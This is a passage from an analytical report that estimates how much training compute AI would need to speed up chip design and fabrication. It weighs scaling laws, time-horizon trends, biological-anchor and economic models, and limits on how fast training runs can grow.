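There is a reasonable case for the simpler chart, which plots progress against time. Compute, spending, staff and algorithms all grew together over these years, so the data can't show which of them drove the trend, and a model based on only one may use the wrong one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is also a trend over time, and it was useful to forecasters for decades even though it has no term for investment. METR's own paper takes the middle position that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, but more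 investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

Predicting capability from the date may well work better for the next year or two, while the inputs keep growing as they have. But this method can't be used to estimate how much compute chipmaking AI needs, because it doesn't measure compute. It also can't predict a slowdown, when faster chip production would matter most. Effective compute is better for both purposes, despite the poor data.

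Even then, the result depends on which trend the model is meant to match. Ho and colleagues note that METR's data may show a shift in 2024 from a doubling every seven months to one every four. If compute grows fivefold a year and Whitfill's exponent of 0.454 holds, a four-month doubling requires algorithms to improve about 20-fold a year, far more than the 3.5-fold Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

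### Progress without larger runs

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09. With the old training methods, a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times the compute. This looks like strong evidence against tying capability to training compute.

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer uses more compute with the same training method. GPT-5 used a different method, with much more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI has since returned to larger training runs with Astra, so the new method did not replace scaling for long. But because the method changed, a compute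 requirement derived from pre-2025 models is probably too high.

The Chinchilla law does not cover this later training, and Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2025, doubts that the method can scale far. It cites an experiment that compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, in which case the first stage of training limits what a model can do.

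The essay acknowledges that more compute could change this, as it did for AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning alone. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 is a reasoning model, although better use of existing abilities would also explain that. The distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones better may matter less for practical work than it seems. An AI that finds the right answer once in 400 attempts is useful only if answers are cheap to check. If each check means processing a wafer, most of the AI's value comes from getting the answer right on the first attempt.

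Users pay for longer reasoning each time they use it, and Fogelson and colleagues report that it has so far brought sharply diminishing gains in time horizons. Still, a given level of skill now depends on the compute used for each task as well as for training, so a single number for training compute leaves out part of the requirement.

### Running out of text

Under the Chinchilla law, training data must grow along with compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that this will become impossible before the end of the decade. Many current models are sparse, which means they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but raises the amount of text they need, perhaps to 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4e27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens and one of 5e28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. The recent training sets that developers have disclosed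 contain 36 to 40 trillion tokens.

If a developer can't get more than 40 trillion tokens and doesn't repeat any, the reducible error of a 1e27 FLOP run is about 0.042 under the scaling law with the re-estimated constants. The limited data accounts for 0.022 of this, which additional compute can't remove. Increasing compute without limit would therefore cut the reducible error by about 47%, while a thousandfold increase in compute with unlimited text would cut it by 71%.

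Developers have ways around the limit. In an experiment the essay cites, repeating a dataset up to about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. That would supply most of the text a 4e27 run needs, but not enough for a 5e28 run. One commenter on the essay doubts that that much repetition would help with the largest datasets, which may already repeat the same ideas many times. Reinforcement learning is more promising because the model generates its own attempts and needs only problems and a grader. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress works by getting more out of each token, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. The shortage of text seems more likely to change how developers use compute than to stop them from using it. It also makes the Chinchilla law less reliable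 for predicting what they will get from that compute.

### Better software instead of more chips

AI might improve its own algorithms so quickly that it reaches the skills needed for chipmaking on roughly the chips that already exist. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only compute drives algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues examine it directly.

They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. The answer is a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

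- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort
- how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to capability

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' index. They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. For the feedback to sustain itself, the second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, meaning that each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, so they conclude that the feedback can't yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

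This conclusion is fragile. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Whether the software route is open therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve, the same uncertainty that made the physical compute in 2031 so hard to estimate.

The strongest reply is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If better AI can't replace those experiments, a fixed stock of chips will limit research however many AI researchers are available. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts that end early, because AI will improve some parts of the training process much faster than others, and the parts that improve slowly will then account for most of the cost.

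The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for chipmaking. AI can speed up AI research by getting better only at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check each result. A rapid software-driven advance could therefore make AI outstanding at programming and mathematics while its usefulness in a fab improved much more slowly.

### Whether the laws carry over to chipmaking

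None of the fits above measures chipmaking ability. The Chinchilla law predicts a model's error on text similar to its training text, so it applies to a fab's records only if the model trains on them. With more compute, a model trained only on public text can learn everything in textbooks and papers about plasma etching, but not the settings that TSMC uses.

The law may take the same form for fab data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on ordinary web text and on computer code, and found nearly the same best split between model size and data for both. The error of a model trained on a chipmaker's process logs might also fall smoothly. But the chipmaker would have limited data, because its records describe only its own processes and machines, and the data term in the law would remain large no matter how many parameters the model had. Training first on public text should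 help, since the model would already have learned the physics, but how much it would help is unknown.

Tacit knowledge is harder still to obtain, because documents don't contain it. If a technician recognises a failing pump by its sound, someone has to record the sound and label it before a model can learn from it. Other facts are unknown until someone runs wafers to discover them, and training compute can only help choose which wafers to run.

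Chip design is much better suited to reinforcement learning because software can check designs, which provides plenty of problems and an easy way to grade solutions. The trend in software time horizons is a fair guide to AI progress in chip design, although design companies keep much of their best code private.

Time horizons can also be misleading for process work, because they count only the hours a skilled person spends working. An experiment that takes three days of an engineer's work and three months of processing in the fab counts as a three-day task. An AI with a three-day horizon might plan the experiment and interpret the results well, but it could complete only about four a year if each depended on the results of the one before.

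## Estimates of the compute requirement

There is no published estimate for chip manufacturing itself, so we have to adapt estimates for automating mental work in general. This requires deciding how much of that work chipmaking needs and, since most of the estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, allowing for six years of improvement.

### Biological anchors

The best-known method treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used it to estimate the training compute for transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that TAI here means a model that, run as many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a much more demanding threshold than doubling the growth of one industry.

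For most of her anchors, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much information as a person would in one second. Her central value is 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central value for the brain. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. She assumes the model has about 3e14 parameters. Her median for D is 22 trillion, according to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

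H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning to run a company. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and splits it into three ranges. The short range has a median of 32 seconds, which gives 1e16 × 32 × 2.2e13 ≈ 7e30 FLOP, close to the 1e31 she gets from her full distributions.

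| Anchor | What sets the compute | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
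| Long horizon | Feedback after 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The nervous systems of all our ancestors | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor is about 1e41 FLOP. Cotra estimates that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3e24 FLOP per second, and multiplies that rate by a billion years.

Her weights reach 50% at very roughly 3e34 FLOP. She ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP and gave less weight to amounts up to 1e27. She argues that some company would probably have trained such a model already if so little compute were enough.

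Chipmaking tasks cover most of Cotra's range of horizons. Software can check a piece of circuit code within minutes, but wafers spend months in the fab before anyone knows whether a new process setting worked. If H is taken literally as the time until feedback, a 17-week wait would make it about 10 million seconds and the requirement 2e36 FLOP. But Cotra points out that a model doesn't have to run for the whole period. If it works for 24 hours in total and then waits for the wafers, H falls to 86,400 seconds and the requirement to 2e34 FLOP.

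Data are a bigger problem than compute, because nobody could run 22 trillion wafer experiments. An AI process engineer would have to learn nearly everything from text, code and simulations. Suppose only one training example in a million were a 17-week experiment and the rest took a second each. The average horizon would be 11 seconds, well within the short range, but training would still need 22 million experiments. The formula gives a usable requirement for chip design, but it is nearly meaningless for process research unless most of the skill transfers from text, code and simulations.

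### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's work on feedback loops, estimated the training compute needed for rising shares of tasks rather than for Cotra's single target. In his 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, his best guesses are that AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks after 1e32 FLOP of training and all of them after 1e36, both with 2020 algorithms. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so diagnosing a faulty pump counts but physically replacing it doesn't. The AI must perform tasks "readily", meaning that companies could profitably reorganise their work around it within a year.

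The evidence for the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and full automation is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest only two orders of magnitude. If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need training over months, the gap is more than five. Davidson settles on four and considers anything from one to eight plausible. If full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, the 20% mark could therefore be anywhere from 1e28 to 1e35 FLOP.

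Davidson models hardware research separately from the rest of the economy. He estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. AI adds to the research effort by automating tasks. If it automates a share x of them, people can move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour, the multiplier could reach 1/(1 − x)^3, given his best guess about how much the tasks people still do limit total output.

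Under that formula, AI must automate between 21% of chip research tasks (if the higher gain applies) and 50% (if the lower one does) to double the research effort. If the automated share rises evenly between Davidson's two points, by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, this would take about 1e32 to 3e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The true figure might be somewhat lower, because Davidson expects software and hardware research to be slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

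Equipment limits the gain, since neither people nor AI can do the work of a lithography machine. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold, compared with sixfold for the economy as a whole. The 100-fold figure seems much too high for process research, which depends on slow wafer runs, but it may be closer to correct for chip design.

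Hardware research in this model also increases the computing power a dollar buys, through better designs and processes, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers. For quantity, Davidson assumes that worldwide spending on computing hardware will double about every three years, or grow 26% a year, once investors recognise AI's potential. He bases this partly on how long fabs take to build and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The assumption doesn't include any speedup from using AI in the factories.

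### GATE and the cost of expanding quickly

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), lets users choose how much training compute full automation requires. In the model, training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, determines what share of tasks AI can do. The compute available for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do them. Part of what they produce pays for more chips, fabs, data centres and research. Because users set the requirement, the model can show what would follow from it but not whether it is right.

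GATE is more useful for its adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity quickly. In a common textbook version, the total adjustment cost rises with the square of the growth rate, so expanding the stock of fabs by 28% a year instead of 14% would quadruple the money lost on things like rush orders, inexperienced staff and machines idle for lack of parts. In a model without adjustment costs, ten years' worth of fabs could be built in one year as soon as AI made them profitable.

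The cost of expanding chip production also affects when AI meets the compute requirement, because the size of the largest training run depends on how many chips the industry has already made. If expansion is expensive, AI meets the requirement later and then raises chip output more slowly.

In GATE's standard version, a planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest. This planner would start building fabs years before AI could do the work that justified them. Real chipmakers worry about empty fabs and would probably wait, so expansion may start too early in the standard version. An optional setting adds uncertainty about what AI will be able to do.

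The model also fits chipmaking poorly because it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks and leaves out the availability of data.

### Multiplying the odds of each step

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the probability of transformative AGI rather than the training compute it would need. They define it as AI that does nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, which they put at $25 an hour. They assign a probability to each necessary step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities.

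| Step, by 2043 | Odds |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap robots of good quality | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
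| All of these | 0.4% |

Their odds for chip production depend on how many wafers AI would need. They argue that about 100,000 would be easy to make and about 1 billion nearly impossible. SEMI expects production of 1.16 million advanced wafers a month in 2026. At that rate, making 100,000 wafers would take less than three days, and making 1 billion would take 72 years.

This range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation it takes to match a person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the human brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central value. They think there is an 80% chance that AGI will need within four orders of magnitude of that. They don't convert this into training compute, but a brain running at that speed for 32 years would perform 1e29 to 1e30 operations, with no allowance for machines learning less efficiently than people.

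Two of their steps don't fit the question of chip manufacturing. An AI that designs chips or plans experiments needs no robots, and growth in chip production is the result we want to predict, so it can't also be a condition. Without those two steps, the combined probability rises to 1.4%. Running costs are then the biggest obstacle, but they matter less in a fab than in most workplaces. A $15 billion fab written off over ten years costs about $4 million a day whether or not it produces anything, so its owner might pay far more than $25 an hour for an AI that does an engineer's work.

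Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but argue that their steps are general enough to cover many paths to AGI and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they expect fab construction to be much faster in that scenario than it is today. Even so, their 0.4% estimate is a poor guide to AI's effect on chipmaking, since AI could miss their target and still double the industry's growth.

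### Choosing a project length

We can also make an estimate that doesn't involve the brain, using METR's time horizons. We can choose the length of project that AI has to handle, then extend the trend in time horizons to estimate the date when it reaches that length.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, thinks AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. There seems to be no similar guess for chipmaking. A month of skilled work (167 hours) might cover a round of process experiments or the redesign of a small machine part, and a year (2,000 hours) might cover a larger part. Developing a whole EUV machine took ASML much longer, but many teams shared the work.

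The essay describes the best current systems as about to reach a horizon of one day, so the table starts at 8 hours of work, with an assumed 5e26 FLOP of training compute for a model with that horizon. The waits use horizon doubling times of four and seven months, both suggested by METR's data. The compute figures use exponents of 0.62, from Ho and colleagues' index, and 0.454, from Whitfill and colleagues.

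| Project length | Wait from an 8-hour horizon | Compute with exponent 0.62 (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Compute with exponent 0.454 (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5–2.6 years | 7e28 | 4e29 |
| 3 months | 2.0–3.5 years | 4e29 | 5e30 |
| 1 year | 2.7–4.6 years | 4e30 | 1e32 |

If AI became able to handle 8-hour tasks in early 2026, it would handle month-long projects between mid-2027 and late 2028, and year-long ones between late 2028 and late 2030. The waits include the effect of better algorithms, while the compute columns show how much compute would be needed if algorithms didn't improve. The first training run to produce an AI that can handle month-long projects could therefore use much less than 4e29 FLOP.

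These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest model used to estimate the exponent of 0.454 was trained with about 4e25 FLOP. The estimated requirement is 10,000 times that for month-long projects and over two million times that for year-long projects. If the exponent were 0.154, as in the simple model of a chain of independent steps, a month-long horizon would require about 2e35 FLOP.

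These horizons allow for failure on half of all projects. In a fab, those failures could also waste months of wafer processing, so the useful horizon would be shorter than the measured one.

However, AI may not need a horizon as long as the whole project. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that people can split most long projects into parts that take less than a year, and suggests that the average employee at an AI company may not stay longer than a year. Splitting a project works best when each person leaves good records. Much of what a fab's engineers know is unwritten, so their work would be harder to split among AI systems with short horizons.

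### Compute gaps from 5e26 FLOP

The table shows the gap between each requirement and the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. For the estimates that assume 2020 algorithms, six years of progress shrink the gap by a factor of 729 if algorithms improve threefold a year, or by a factor of a million if they improve tenfold a year. "Closed" means that a run of 5e26 FLOP would already be enough.

| Requirement | FLOP | Gap with no algorithmic progress | Gap at 3 times a year | Gap at 10 times a year |
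|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 | 20 | Closed | Closed |
| Short-horizon anchor | 1e31 | 20,000 | 27 | Closed |
| Medium-horizon anchor | 3e34 | 60 million | 82,000 | 60 |
| Long-horizon anchor | 1e38 | 200 billion | 270 million | 200,000 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 200 trillion | 270 billion | 200 million |
| 20% of cognitive tasks | 1e32 | 200,000 | 270 | Closed |
| 50% of cognitive tasks (interpolated) | 3e33 | 6 million | 8,200 | 6 |
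| All cognitive tasks | 1e36 | 2 billion | 2.7 million | 2,000 |
| Month-long projects (2026 algorithms) | 4e29 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Year-long projects (2026 algorithms) | 1e32 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The last two rows already assume 2026 algorithms, so they get no further reduction. GATE has no row because its users set the requirement.

Horizon length affects the compute requirement most. Going from Cotra's short horizons to her long ones multiplies it by 10 million. Going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them multiplies it by 10,000, and assuming tenfold rather than threefold algorithmic progress divides it by about 1,400.

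*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that algorithmic progress mattered more for the forecast date. It cites a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

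The essay adds that the choice of horizon hardly matters when compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude in total, but this is true only of Cotra's weighted average, in which the high and low anchors largely cancel out. If process research needs long-horizon training, the difference is seven orders of magnitude, more than half of the total.

Davidson's figures and threefold algorithmic progress imply that AI that doubles the research effort in chip hardware would take about 1e29 to 4e30 FLOP to train with 2026 algorithms. Estimates for month-long and year-long projects range from 7e28 to 1e32 FLOP. A reasonable working range for engineering at a computer is therefore 1e29 to 1e31 FLOP, or 200 to 20,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

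The overlap between the two methods is only weak support for the range, because both depend on guesses about which work matters and neither uses data from chipmaking. The range also leaves out robots. It is an estimate of the compute needed for useful AI engineers, not for the 28% threshold, because doubling the research effort wouldn't necessarily double the growth in wafer output.

### Objections and replies

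*Biological Anchors* is about a dispute between Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the comparisons with the brain, and he expected someone to discover a new way of building AI that would make the calculations irrelevant. In that case, trends in algorithmic efficiency would be as little help in estimating the requirement as improvements to balloons would have been in predicting the first aeroplane.

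Cotra's defenders reply that this hasn't happened. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the scaling laws have mostly held through 2026 and that progress has been about as smooth as she assumed. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an introduction to her method, claims more modestly that training runs will probably reach some of the larger anchors this century, which strongly suggests that transformative AI is feasible whichever anchor is right. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't help much with chipmaking, where it matters whether the requirement is 1e29 or 1e36 FLOP.

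Cotra assumed that the data requirement would grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but the Chinchilla scaling law implies that the two should grow at the same rate. At 20 tokens per parameter, her model with 3e14 parameters would need 6e15 tokens, about 270 times her figure of 22 trillion. This would raise the short-horizon requirement from 1e31 to about 3e33 FLOP.

But a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that evolution may have made the brain larger than it would otherwise need to be because getting more data would take a longer childhood. AI developers can instead use a smaller model and more text. Another commenter replies that the total compute would be about the same, and that a larger model learns faster from new data. Faster learning is particularly relevant to fabs, where new data are scarce and expensive.

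Davidson calls the 20% starting point for task shares fairly arbitrary, says the share would be hard to measure, and notes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks. Task weights based on the whole economy in 2020 are also a poor guide to the work in a fab. An AI could do 95% of the work of designing a lithography machine and still depend on a few specialists for the optics. The last 5% would then determine how many machines ASML could deliver.

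Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, as well as with his best guesses. The median time between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and another tenth over 12.5. Another strength of the model is that it uses shares of tasks instead of a single threshold, so it can represent AI helping long before it can do everything. But the runs don't show which tasks would hold up chipmaking.

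Recent AI systems are the most direct test of these requirements, and they suggest that some are too high. Samsung reports that Claude Code did more than a month's chip design work in about two days. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a training run of 1e27 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 7e29 FLOP in 2020. That is less than a hundredth of Davidson's requirement for 20% of cognitive tasks and far below Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Unless Claude Code's model used far more compute than the largest known runs, either the requirements for this kind of work were too high or algorithms have improved much faster than threefold a year.

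Cotra anticipated part of this in her report. She thought models trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of valuable human work, and writing code was one of her main examples. Samsung's project also falls short of Davidson's standard if engineers have to check all the results for serious mistakes, and a single project doesn't show that AI can readily do a fifth of all cognitive work.

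*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that recent evidence supports a higher compute requirement. AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI, so the essay rules out the anchor based on horizons of seconds. But this confuses Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training, with METR's, which concerns the tasks a finished model can do. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do hours of work is evidence that short-horizon training can teach models to do long tasks, which favours Cotra's lower-compute anchors.

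Later reinforcement learning on longer tasks weakens that evidence somewhat. The evidence comes from software and chip design, so it supports lowering the compute requirement for chip design but not for process research.

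## How fast training compute can grow

Useful AI chip engineers might need training runs of 1e29 to 1e31 FLOP with today's algorithms, which is 100 to 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that scale in three to six years. But much of the recent growth came from one-time changes. If training compute grew only as fast as chip factories and chip designs improve, the same increase would take 10 to 30 years.

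### What made training runs larger

Epoch AI separated the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 3.74–4.62 |

The fivefold growth used in the calculations so far is Epoch AI's estimate for language models since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. These three parts multiply to only about 3.6, because data on one or more of them is missing for many models. Developers may also be getting slightly more computation out of each chip, but Epoch has data on this for only 22 models.

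Longer runs will stop contributing soon. A developer that starts a run early has to use older chips and algorithms, so at some point waiting is better than training for longer. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or algorithms once the run has started. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g a year, a run of L years gives

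effective compute ∝ L × g^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln(g). If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, g is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure and expects the longest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the best length falls to 4.6 months, and some developers may have reached the limit already.

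Epoch estimates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Without that growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers also can't repeat the gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

The number of chips per run is growing because the industry makes more AI chips each year and the leading developers use a larger share of them. Chip production can keep growing for decades, but the developers' share can't exceed 100%.

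### The pace since 2024

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown faster since August 2024, at 3.3-fold a year, though errors in the data could put the true figure anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. The record went from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024 to a projected 1.1 million at its successor, Colossus 2, in July 2026.

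Epoch expects no data center much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites should then bring the record back to the trend. One is Meta's Hyperion, which should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. If Hyperion trained only one model for nine months, at the speed per chip of the Llama 3.1 run, it would perform about 3.5e28 operations. With 8-bit arithmetic it might reach 7e28, still short of 1e29. A larger run would have to link several campuses, which so far has worked only at smaller scales.

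Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers are growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

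AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total grows because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% over that year. If those three companies took all of that compute, their combined total would rise only three- to fivefold.

### Epoch's limits for 2030

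In a 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips available for one run | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
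| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | Delays similar to today's | 3e30–1e32 |

The latency limit exists because a model's layers have to run one after another, and each training step has to finish before the next begins. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this does little to reduce the number of steps. They can ignore the limit in the lower part of the 1e29 to 1e31 range, but it could matter near the top.

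The power estimate starts from the Llama run, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. It would last seven months, which is within the limit calculated above unless algorithms improve much faster than threefold a year.

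A company that runs short of power can pay for new power stations. Epoch thought this would take three to five years and that the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Power is therefore a less strict limit than it appears to be in the table.

The supply of chips could also grow fairly slowly and still be enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP. Epoch's central figure is 100 million H100 equivalents for a run of 9e29 FLOP, so a run of 2e29 would need about 22 million, slightly more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew only 1.55-fold a year from then on, it would reach about 180 million by the end of 2030, and the run would need an eighth of it.

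The largest training run has to grow 3.4-fold a year from Astra to reach Epoch's figure of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. That is slower than the historical trend and about as fast as the largest data centres have been growing, so the figure still looks reasonable two years later. However, 2e29 FLOP is near the bottom of the range for AI chip engineers, and the top of that range is 50 times higher.

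### Longer lead times

In a later article, Epoch AI argues that the growth of compute will slow because bigger investments take longer to turn into working computers. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new fab has to be built.

| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| To buy chips | $30 million–1 billion | About 6 months |
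| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch argues that investors won't fund a thousandfold increase without knowing what it will earn, so they will fund a smaller step and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next. Longer lead times delay each decision. At OpenAI's growth rate when Epoch wrote this, the company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the delays move that to about 2035.

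In the extreme case where investors waited for each tenfold increase in compute to be finished before ordering the next, and each took the four to five years of a new fab, compute would grow by only 1.6 to 1.8 times a year. In practice the steps overlap, because developers order the next data centre before the last one has paid off. Steps can also be shorter. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

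The leading companies show little sign of this slowdown so far. Epoch's article put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, while its newer figure for growth in the company's compute spending is threefold a year. The argument for a slowdown applies to a company's whole stock of chips, and Epoch thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of their compute. Astra is too small to fit that trend, so developers either haven't increased the share or have used the increase for other kinds of research.

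### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much compute would be available in that scenario. He expected chip performance per unit area to improve 1.35-fold a year and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year, which together would increase the world's AI compute 2.2-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share of that compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

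Part of this forecast can now be checked. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch's estimate is about 20 million. He was also close on the leading company, which he expected to use about 9% of the total. OpenAI's fleet of 1.7 million H100 equivalents is 8.5% of Epoch's total, or somewhat more if some of the chips in that total weren't yet in operation.

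But training runs have been smaller than he expected. In his scenario, a run of 4e27 FLOP finishes in February 2026. That is four times the estimate for Astra, which came out seven months later. He assumed that the leading company would spend 40% of its compute on training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs make up a minority of research and development spending on compute, based on the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. So developers may well have enough chips for a larger run but be using them for something else.

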